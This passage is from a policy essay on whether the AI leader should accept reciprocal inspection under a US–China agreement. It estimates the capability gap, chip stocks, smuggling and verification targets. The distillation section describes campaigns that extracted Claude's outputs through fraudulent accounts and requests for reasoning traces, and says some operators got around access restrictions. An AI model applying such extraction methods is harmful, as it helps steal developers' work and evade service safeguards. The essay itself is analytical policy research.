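These cases are good evidence against a general rule that technological leaders should refuse equal inspection. Leaders accepted it for centrifuges and chemicals, where inspectors could look for a physical sign of a violation, such as highly enriched gas or a banned chemical, and ignore most of the process behind it. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked the same way. In biology, the US government did not believe any such sign existed. For AI, a chip count might be that sign if an agreement limits computing power, but a ban on certain kinds of research would be closer to the biological case.

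AI companies have a problem that chemical companies did not, because their most valuable product, a model's weights, is a file. An engineer who learns a rival's chemical process still has to build a plant, and a country with a stolen centrifuge design may spend years learning to make the parts, but a follower with enough chips could use copied weights at once. Covering a machine does not protect the weights if someone can copy them through a network cable or onto a small drive. An AI agreement would therefore have to control what inspectors connect to the computers, and a single failure could do more damage than many visits to a chemical plant.

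However, purely physical visits may expose less of the most valuable know-how in AI than they did in chemistry. The Monsanto engineer learned from pipes and gauges in plain view and from paper records he could read. An inspector walking through a data center cannot see model weights or training recipes.

Training methods are more like a chemical process than like a set of weights, because a follower has to do a lot of work to benefit from them. Chemical companies protected similar secrets by keeping inspectors away from the relevant records.

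AI inspectors would probably also visit the same places more often. Chemical inspectors have thousands of plants to choose from, so they rarely have reason to return to the same one, and the convention limits how often they can. The largest AI training runs take place at a small number of sites belonging to a few companies. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might use each government's own inspectors instead of an international staff with its own secrecy rules. Each side could still reject individual inspectors, but it would have to assume that the rest told their government everything they saw.

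Baker thinks countries could reduce these dangers to a level they accepted in nuclear arms control, if researchers develop secure ways to check AI chips without revealing companies' data or software. Companies might still dislike having foreign inspectors near their computers, but governments accepted similar risks at nuclear sites. Baker also notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and suggests starting with a limited system for AI that countries could expand later.

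A leading AI company could repeat the Monsanto trial before any Chinese inspector arrives, to find out how much a limited visit reveals. It could invite an engineer from another American laboratory to spend two days in a data center under the proposed rules, then ask the engineer to write down everything that would help a competitor.

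## Measurements of the AI lead and of how know-how already spreads

A trial visit could measure what an inspector learns. To judge how much that would hurt it, a leader would also need to know how far ahead it is, how much of that lead is know-how, and how much of the know-how its rival is already getting by other routes. Evaluators have measured the size of the lead fairly well in 2026, but nobody has properly measured the other two.

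### How evaluators turn test scores into months

The US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the most fully explained estimate of the AI lead. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

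CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, with the five fields weighted equally. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and every 400 points of extra ability multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

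To measure the lead in months, CAISI looked for an older American model with a similar score. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek could take more or less than eight months to catch up with GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, mainly because DeepSeek reported different tests. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so these tests barely distinguish the two models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, but not on private tests they haven't seen.

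*How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Most leading Chinese models are open, so this is close to a comparison between China and the United States.

### Estimates from 2026

The gap seemed to narrow over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity, it matched a model from February, a gap of four months.

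On July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited tests in which K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, which Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports as a gap of weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at four months or more, most likely six.

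K3 was much weaker at hacking than at coding. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes had it attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed in all 41 attempts to build an exploit that would let an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models succeeded in about 20. A follower can therefore be level with the leader in one field and far behind in another, and a government worried about cyberattacks would care more about the gap in hacking.

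The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap has not shrunk steadily. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap on Epoch's chart at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It puts K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. In a separate comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI found that an average gap of 8 points in early 2026 corresponded to four months. At that rate, K3's 5-point gap would be about two and a half months.

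| Estimate | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| CAISI, June 2026 release | GLM-5.2 | 6 months; 4 in cybersecurity |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 release | Kimi K3 | Weeks |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 release | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Index points converted at this year's rate | Kimi K3 | About 2.5 months |
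| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model at the time | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. But in December the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

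China lost less ground over the two months than the rankings suggest, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more private questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and 12th on the new one. 祁 thinks the new tests may show a difference that the old ones hid, and asks whether the United States is pulling ahead again or has only released its latest models first.

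### Unreleased models

Nearly all these estimates compare models that anyone can use, so they leave out anything laboratories haven't released. Suppose the leader finishes each model three months before releasing it, and the follower releases each model as soon as it is finished. If the released models are six months apart, the laboratories are nine months apart. The follower may also be holding models back, but Chinese companies that compete by publishing their models' weights have less reason to wait.

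As a small example, CAISI's tests included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. Mythos scored 57% at building exploits for known software flaws, compared with 41% for the best generally available model and 21% for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, which tests ordinary programming, Mythos scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Counting Mythos therefore makes the American lead look much larger in hacking but about the same in ordinary programming.

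### How much of the lead is know-how?

Inspectors can learn a training method but cannot take a data center with them, so inspection puts at risk only the part of the lead that comes from know-how. Benchmarks cannot isolate that part. SCSP makes a similar point about China's progress, which would raise benchmark scores whether it came from Chinese engineering or from copying American models.

Some indirect evidence suggests that chips account for much of the lead. Bloomberg Intelligence says American laboratories rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese ones use a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be closer to the American models in post-training than in pre-training. Pre-training is the huge first stage that creates the base model, and post-training then teaches that model to reason and carry out tasks. A shortage of chips should hurt pre-training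 most, because it has traditionally used most of the computing power. But pre-training also depends on data and recipes that the follower may lack.

A simple calculation illustrates how large the effect of chips could be. Suppose each country's computing power doubles every six months, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months. The second figure is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for language models, which had wide margins of error. Progress may have sped up since. Over two years, computing power doubles four times and better methods add the equivalent of three more doublings, for a total of seven, or one every 3.4 months.

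A follower that knows everything the leader knows but has half the computing power is one doubling behind, so it trails by 3.4 months. With a quarter, it trails by 6.9 months, which is almost exactly Epoch's average gap. In that case the leader's whole advantage would be in chips, and it would have no net advantage in know-how for inspectors to erode. With a tenth, the follower should trail by more than 11 months. If it trailed by only seven, it would have to be using better methods than the leader or getting help from the leader's models.

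This calculation makes it risky to assume that a seven-month lead consists entirely of secret know-how. It doesn't prove that the American lead in know-how is small, because nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power each uses for its best model, and a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much a single training run uses.

### Publication and open weights

Some know-how spreads because laboratories publish it. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper describing its training method. R1 came out when the gap in Epoch's index was at its smallest.

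The average lag also gives a rough limit on how long a released capability stays exclusive. If Chinese models match American ones after four to eight months, the know-how behind the American models has either spread or become unnecessary by then. A particular recipe may stay secret longer, because a rival can get the same result without it.

Borrowing goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. This is good for American companies but helps the realists' argument a little. The follower has already published part of what equal inspection would expose, so an American inspector would learn nothing from seeing those weights, while the leading American weights are still secret.

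### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies and agencies now accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale, through false accounts and intermediaries that hide who is asking.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

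Anthropic's later figures were larger. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September the company attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the September report's total at nearly 200 million, across five campaigns. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot simply be added together.

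All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants tighter export controls on chips. But others have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in an advisory and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies wrote that distillation makes development significantly faster, but they did not estimate how many months it saves.

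Their advisory is imprecise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the first R1, so the agencies may mean later versions, or the list may be wrong. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The two models launched only 37 days apart, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot could hardly have pre-trained a model of K3's size in that time, so it presumably used the data in post-training, where Mowshowitz thought K3 was closest to the American models.

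Distillation copies what a model does and reveals much less about how its developer built it. A model's answers do not contain the original training data, the settings or the cluster design. Some requests come closer to revealing the method. For example, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade other answers, which produces the kind of feedback developers use in training.

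A student model also learns little about subjects on which its teacher refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards that restrict hacking work, but a lack of training on hacking could also explain the weakness.

### Employees and theft

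Know-how also moves with people. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, list spies and returning employees among the American sources of Chinese capability, along with smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments. They do not estimate how much each source contributes. An engineer who changes employers may legally take years of experience, including knowledge of which ideas failed, and there is no count of such transfers comparable to Anthropic's.

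In the best-documented theft, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, while he was involved with technology companies in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. The files covered cluster engineering, the know-how most exposed to an inspector who walks through a data center, though such an inspector would not see the detailed documents Ding took. Ding began copying files in 2022, and the charges became public only in 2024, so thefts happening now may not come to light for years.

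### What inspection would add

A follower's inspectors cannot give it a secret it already has. The leak that matters is only what they reveal beyond what the follower would soon have learned anyway. This is a strong reply to the realist objection in cases where the follower has already obtained the leader's secrets through spies, employees or distillation.

How much an inspection leaks also depends on when the follower would have learned the information anyway. Suppose a training method would save the follower four months of work, but a paper will reveal it in one month. An inspector who reveals it today adds at most one month to the leak. If the leader has instead been using the method in secret and will not release anything based on it for another five months, the follower would have to wait six months to learn it, and the inspector's report saves the follower the full four months of work.

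Inspection is therefore most dangerous for models that the leader has not released. A follower can distill a released model by sending it millions of questions, but it can't do this with an unreleased one. If American companies hold their best models back for longer, distillation will reveal less about the newest work, and inspecting the data centers where they train those models could reveal relatively more.

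A follower could already have much of the leader's know-how and still need inspections to check compliance, because knowing how to train a model is different from knowing whether a rival is training one. For example, a Chinese company can use distillation to imitate Claude without its government learning the size of Anthropic's next training run. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that states cannot reliably find out in detail what computations other states are running. This seems to undercut the claim that espionage has already revealed everything, but much of the know-how could still have spread.

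The reply will weaken if American companies succeed in protecting their secrets. Anthropic has added systems to detect distillation, shares evidence with other laboratories, and is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful as training data. 祁 also describes American companies as trying to limit how far their capabilities spread, which would make Chinese companies rely more on their own chips, data and methods. If these defenses work, more of what inspectors learn will be information that would not have leaked otherwise.

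Legal access may also make stolen information more useful. A spy may bring home documents about ten methods without knowing which one the laboratory used. An inspector who sees the workload or can question the staff might find out. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less valuable. A follower that doubts its stolen data would gain more from an inspection that confirms some of it, even if the inspector sees nothing entirely new.

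An agreement that slows the leader could also reduce the other leaks. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on each new American model, fewer new models would give Chinese companies less to copy. If it comes mostly from Chinese chips and researchers, a slowdown that did not bind China would let Chinese companies catch up.

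### Putting real figures into the example

Only one number in the earlier worked example, the eight-month lead, can be replaced with a good estimate. Most estimates of the lead for models released in 2026 are between about four and eight months.

| Quantity | Invented value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | 8 months | Mostly 4 to 8 months between released models; unknown for unreleased ones |
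| Part due to computing power | 3 months | Unknown; 3.4 months if the follower has half as much, under the assumptions above |
| Know-how only the leader has | 6 months | Unknown |
| Know-how only the follower has | 1 month | Unknown |
| Share inspectors would learn | 2% to 100% | Unknown; depends on access and has to be tested |
| Share that would leak anyway | Half | Unknown; Anthropic has counted exchanges, but not months saved |

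Suppose the lead is seven months and the follower has half the leader's computing power. Chips then account for 3.4 months of the lead, and the leader's net advantage in know-how is 3.6 months instead of the 5 in the example. If each side's inspectors learned 30% of the other side's secrets, the lead would fall by 1.1 months instead of 1.5. If half of that would have leaked anyway, inspection itself would shorten the lead by about 0.5 months. If the follower had only a quarter of the leader's computing power, the leader would have almost no net advantage in know-how, and an equal leak would hardly change the lead.

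The share of know-how that would leak anyway is probably the easiest unknown to estimate better. An American laboratory could train two copies of a small model, one with answers from its best model and one without, and measure how much extra work the second needed to catch up. The result would let researchers convert Anthropic's count of exchanges into a rough number of months, though it would not cover leaks through theft or departing employees.

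## What the leader would learn by watching the follower

Equal inspection also sends the leader's inspectors to the follower's sites, where they might find a secret project before it overtakes the leader's. They could confirm that the follower is keeping an agreed limit, so that the leader could keep it too without worrying about losing its lead. They could also show how large that lead is. A government that thinks it is a year ahead when it is only a month ahead may become complacent, and one that makes the opposite mistake may race unnecessarily.

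How much the leader gains from inspection depends on what it could learn anyway through unilateral monitoring, meaning satellites, spies and open sources. As with the harm from a leak, only what inspection adds should count. The CIA expected in 1951 that inspectors would learn more in a closed country than in an open one, and China's data centers are still hard to study from abroad. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the largest tenant does not file the annual report that American listed companies must publish, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

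### One data center from above

Outsiders can still learn a lot about a single large site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Satellite images show the cooling units on a building, though not the chips inside. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the building's computers can draw.

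The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it had far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average for power in the same space. The four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To tell which buildings were running, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images. Three buildings were running, and the pair expected the fourth to start by December.

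They then inferred which chips were inside from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that the site was using about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 76% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a common unit. Horinger therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is only about 12%.

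Inspectors who counted the chips could replace that fourfold range with a single number. They would do much less to give the leader earlier warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so anyone who bought satellite pictures had about 20 months' notice. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, assuming that a building now under construction takes about as long as earlier ones and that its racks fill to the local average of 76%.

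### Estimates for the whole country

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up all the chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad.

| Source of chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
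| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. A colleague independently reached almost the same figure by starting from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten or so. It relied on company reports and sales data for the chips that China buys legally or makes itself, but it had much less evidence on smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of the total.

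A large site can also be hard to identify. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, had finished a data center stocked only with Chinese chips and switched on part of it by July. At full power it would be much larger than Horinger. But in November, Cottier and Bye named only two Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and neither has Z.ai in its name. Z.ai may rent one of them, most of its own site may still have been switched off, or the report may have been wrong. An inspector could probably find out which in a single visit.

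Reporters sometimes learn things that satellites cannot show. People familiar with DeepSeek's plans say the company will install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Satellite images would allow only a rough estimate of that number, and only once the cooling units were on the roof.

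### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk's, with a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about eight times Horinger's capacity. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000, though courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. To estimate the rest, Epoch had to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that authorities and reporters detect about 25%, but possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%.

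Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggled chips make it harder to verify a limit. Inspectors who check declared chips against production and sales records need to know how many chips China started with, and smuggling could make that figure wrong by a million or more. The chips are not necessarily in a secret giant cluster, since many dealers sell a few hundred at a time, and ChinaTalk doubts how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters because Nvidia would not service them. Epoch notes that selling these chips is legal inside China, so their owners could declare them without confessing to a crime at home. They might still hesitate, because a declaration would help American prosecutors find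 their suppliers.

In March 2026, American prosecutors accused three men of sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men staged thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers. They allegedly moved labels and serial numbers onto some of them with a hair dryer, then used them to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and later a US Commerce Department inspection. The defendants are presumed innocent, but if the account is right, inspectors need to test servers as well as count them.

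Inspectors in China would not see the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. According to ChinaTalk, delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, but engineers who carry the data with them avoid much of that problem. Daley points out that a real agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need help from the other countries that host chips.

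### What the chips are doing

Outsiders know even less about how China uses its chips than about how many it has. Some evidence connects the chips to the military. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. In December, American prosecutors added a fourth defendant to the server case. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of his companies allegedly develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. These cases suggest that military suppliers can get the chips, but 56 are far too few to train a frontier model, and purchase records don't show how the buyers used them.

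Cottier and Bye could see that Horinger's fans were turning, but not whether the computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building might not be able to tell either. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with uranium, where inspectors can measure the level of enrichment. Computations leave no such physical trace. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, lists facts governments might want to confirm, such as whether a cluster is only running finished models, or whether a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the demand for such checks.

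Outsiders often don't know which chips trained a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. DeepSeek's technical reports don't disclose whether it trained on Huawei chips, although many other reports suggest it did. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder to judge how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own chips. The answer matters to Washington because China could close the gap despite export controls if it no longer needed Nvidia chips.

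### What Chinese companies already publish

Equal inspection would probably give the leader very little new know-how, because Chinese companies already publish many of their weights and methods. Testers such as CAISI can also use what is published to judge how far ahead the leader is, without sending anyone to China.

But companies choose what to publish, and a military project would publish nothing. A company could also stop releasing its weights when a model became valuable enough to keep secret. Even a company that publishes everything does so after training is over, which may be too late for a warning. The leader would therefore gain more from learning about unfinished and secret projects than from seeing how DeepSeek or Z.ai trained a model they have already released.

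### Putting a value on warning

To compare the value of warning with the lead lost through a leak, suppose again that the leader is 8 months ahead. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the follower has a hidden project that would erase the whole lead, and that inspection would catch such a project 80% of the time. Like the earlier figures, these are invented. If the leader can respond to every warning in time to keep its lead, inspection saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 8 = 0.64 months of lead.

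This is less than the 1.5 months of lead lost if inspectors learn 30% of each side's know-how, and slightly less than the 0.75 months lost to inspection if half of that know-how would soon have leaked anyway. But it is more than six times the 0.1 months lost if inspectors learn only 2%. Watching the follower can therefore make up for a small leak, but not a large one.

The result depends heavily on how many hidden projects satellites and spies would find without inspection. If they would find half, inspection raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80% and saves only 0.1 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.24 months. The table shows how likely a hidden project must be for the warning to save as much time as the leak loses.

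| Cost of the leak (months) | If only inspection would catch a hidden project | If satellites and spies would catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 63% |

A cautious government might accept inspection at lower odds than these, to avoid the risk of losing all 8 months at once.

#### Would a warning come in time?

The leader might respond to a warning by speeding up its own work, imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement, all of which take time. Daley writes that if a system detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". If half the detections came too late, the saving in the first example would fall from 0.64 months to 0.32. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during training, with a fast way to challenge suspicious activity.

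A detection rate of 80% may also be too optimistic. Inspectors who visit only declared data centers will not come across an undeclared one, just as the IAEA's early inspectors missed nuclear facilities that governments had not declared. To find one, inspectors would have to notice that chips were missing from the accounts, or have the right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. But if inspection leaks only 0.1 months and nothing else would reveal a hidden project, inspection is worthwhile even if it catches only one hidden project in eight.

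#### How likely is a hidden project?

A secret project that relied on sheer computing power would be hard to assemble. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To match it in secret, China would need about 60% of the chips that ChinaTalk counted in the country. Huawei could not quickly make up the difference, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. On these figures, 10% may be too high for a project of that size, though a training run does not have to fill a data center as large as Colossus 2.

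The follower might need far fewer chips if it found a better method. Daley warns that more efficient algorithms could let a training run stay within a limit on computation and still produce the abilities the limit was meant to prevent. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this too.

A hidden project would also be more dangerous under an agreement that slowed the leader. A follower working in secret might need a smaller cluster to overtake a leader that has stopped at an agreed limit than to overtake one that keeps improving. Warning of a hidden project is therefore worth more to a leader that has agreed to slow down than to one that has agreed only to declare its large training runs.

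### A leader that expects to win for good

Under equal inspection, the follower gets a warning too. Daley's argument for monitoring depends on three conditions that a leader might not accept. Both sides must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the cost of mobilizing in an emergency after a surprise must exceed the benefit of concealment. Daley concludes that a leader that does expect a lasting monopoly has no incentive to take part.

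This objection is stronger than the one about the leak, because even carefully designed inspections would not remove it. The leader also cannot compare a permanent victory with a few weeks of lead, so the calculation in months no longer helps.

But the same stakes make a hidden rival more frightening. Suppose the leader thinks inspection would lower its own chance of a lasting monopoly by 10 percentage points, by warning the follower, and lower the follower's chance of winning one in secret by 4 points. If the leader considers winning as good as losing is bad, it should refuse inspection. If the warning would lower its chance by only 2 points, it should accept. To choose sensibly, the leader needs to know how far ahead it is and how likely a hidden project is, and inspection would provide some of that information. Chinese models trail by only several months, so a leader would have to be very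 confident that progress will speed up to count on a permanent monopoly.

Some influential Americans want to preserve the lead. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. In his September essay calling for slower progress, Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China and crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry responded angrily, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese officials may have trouble distinguishing a wish to stay ahead from an expectation of a permanent monopoly.

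American leaders have also said that whether they slow down depends on what China does. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if AI's risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December 2026 he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. That July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP.

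Vance did not promise that the United States would pause if it could verify that China had paused, and a politician who opposes a slowdown for other reasons may use China as an excuse. Still, both Vance and Amodei wanted to know whether China would stop. A reliable yes or no would answer that, and neither made a slowdown depend on seeing how Chinese companies train their models.

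## Design studies of narrow inspection targets

Inspectors can sometimes determine whether a project complies by checking a narrow target, such as the number of chips in a building, and leaving everything else closed. Three long studies analyze which targets could support an agreement on AI, but none ran trials, so none measured what inspectors would learn in a real data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, led by researchers at the American institute RAND, draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. Harack and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rely on published research and less formal conversations.

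### How the studies choose targets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks verification into four questions. Did each declared use of computing power happen as declared? Did it follow the rules? Does the declared work account for everything the known data centers did? Are there any hidden clusters? Inspectors can check some rules with only some of the answers. To check a cap on how many chips a country owns, for example, they need a list of its clusters and a search for hidden ones, but they don't need to know what any chip is doing.

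A country that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 40% of hidden clusters. A careful cheat would build a hidden cluster, with a 60% chance of escaping detection. Letting inspectors read training code at declared sites would expose a great deal of know-how without changing that 60%. The leader therefore has good reason to refuse more access at declared sites until inspectors are about as good at finding hidden clusters as they are at catching violations at declared sites.

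Harack and colleagues focus on what inspectors would learn besides compliance. The risk to secrets depends partly on how sensitive that information is, how much of it is unrelated to the rule, and what the rival can already learn through unilateral monitoring. A check that showed only compliance might pose no such risk.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how to verify where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine. These three targets were chosen mainly to illustrate the range of methods. The paper finds that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more human visitors, who would remember what they saw, than one signed after several years of research.

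### Five targets, from least to most revealing

The last column of this table is a judgment, not a finding of the studies.

| Target | Rules it can check | What else inspectors could learn | Whom that probably helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | A cap on chips; a ban on moving them | Shortages, suppliers, places to attack | Leader |
| Power and total computing use | A cap on total computing; a shutdown | When large jobs run; how well a cluster works | Could be either |
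| Whether a training run stayed under a limit | A cap on the size of training runs | Almost nothing if the protections hold; code, data and weights if they fail | Neither, or the follower if they fail |
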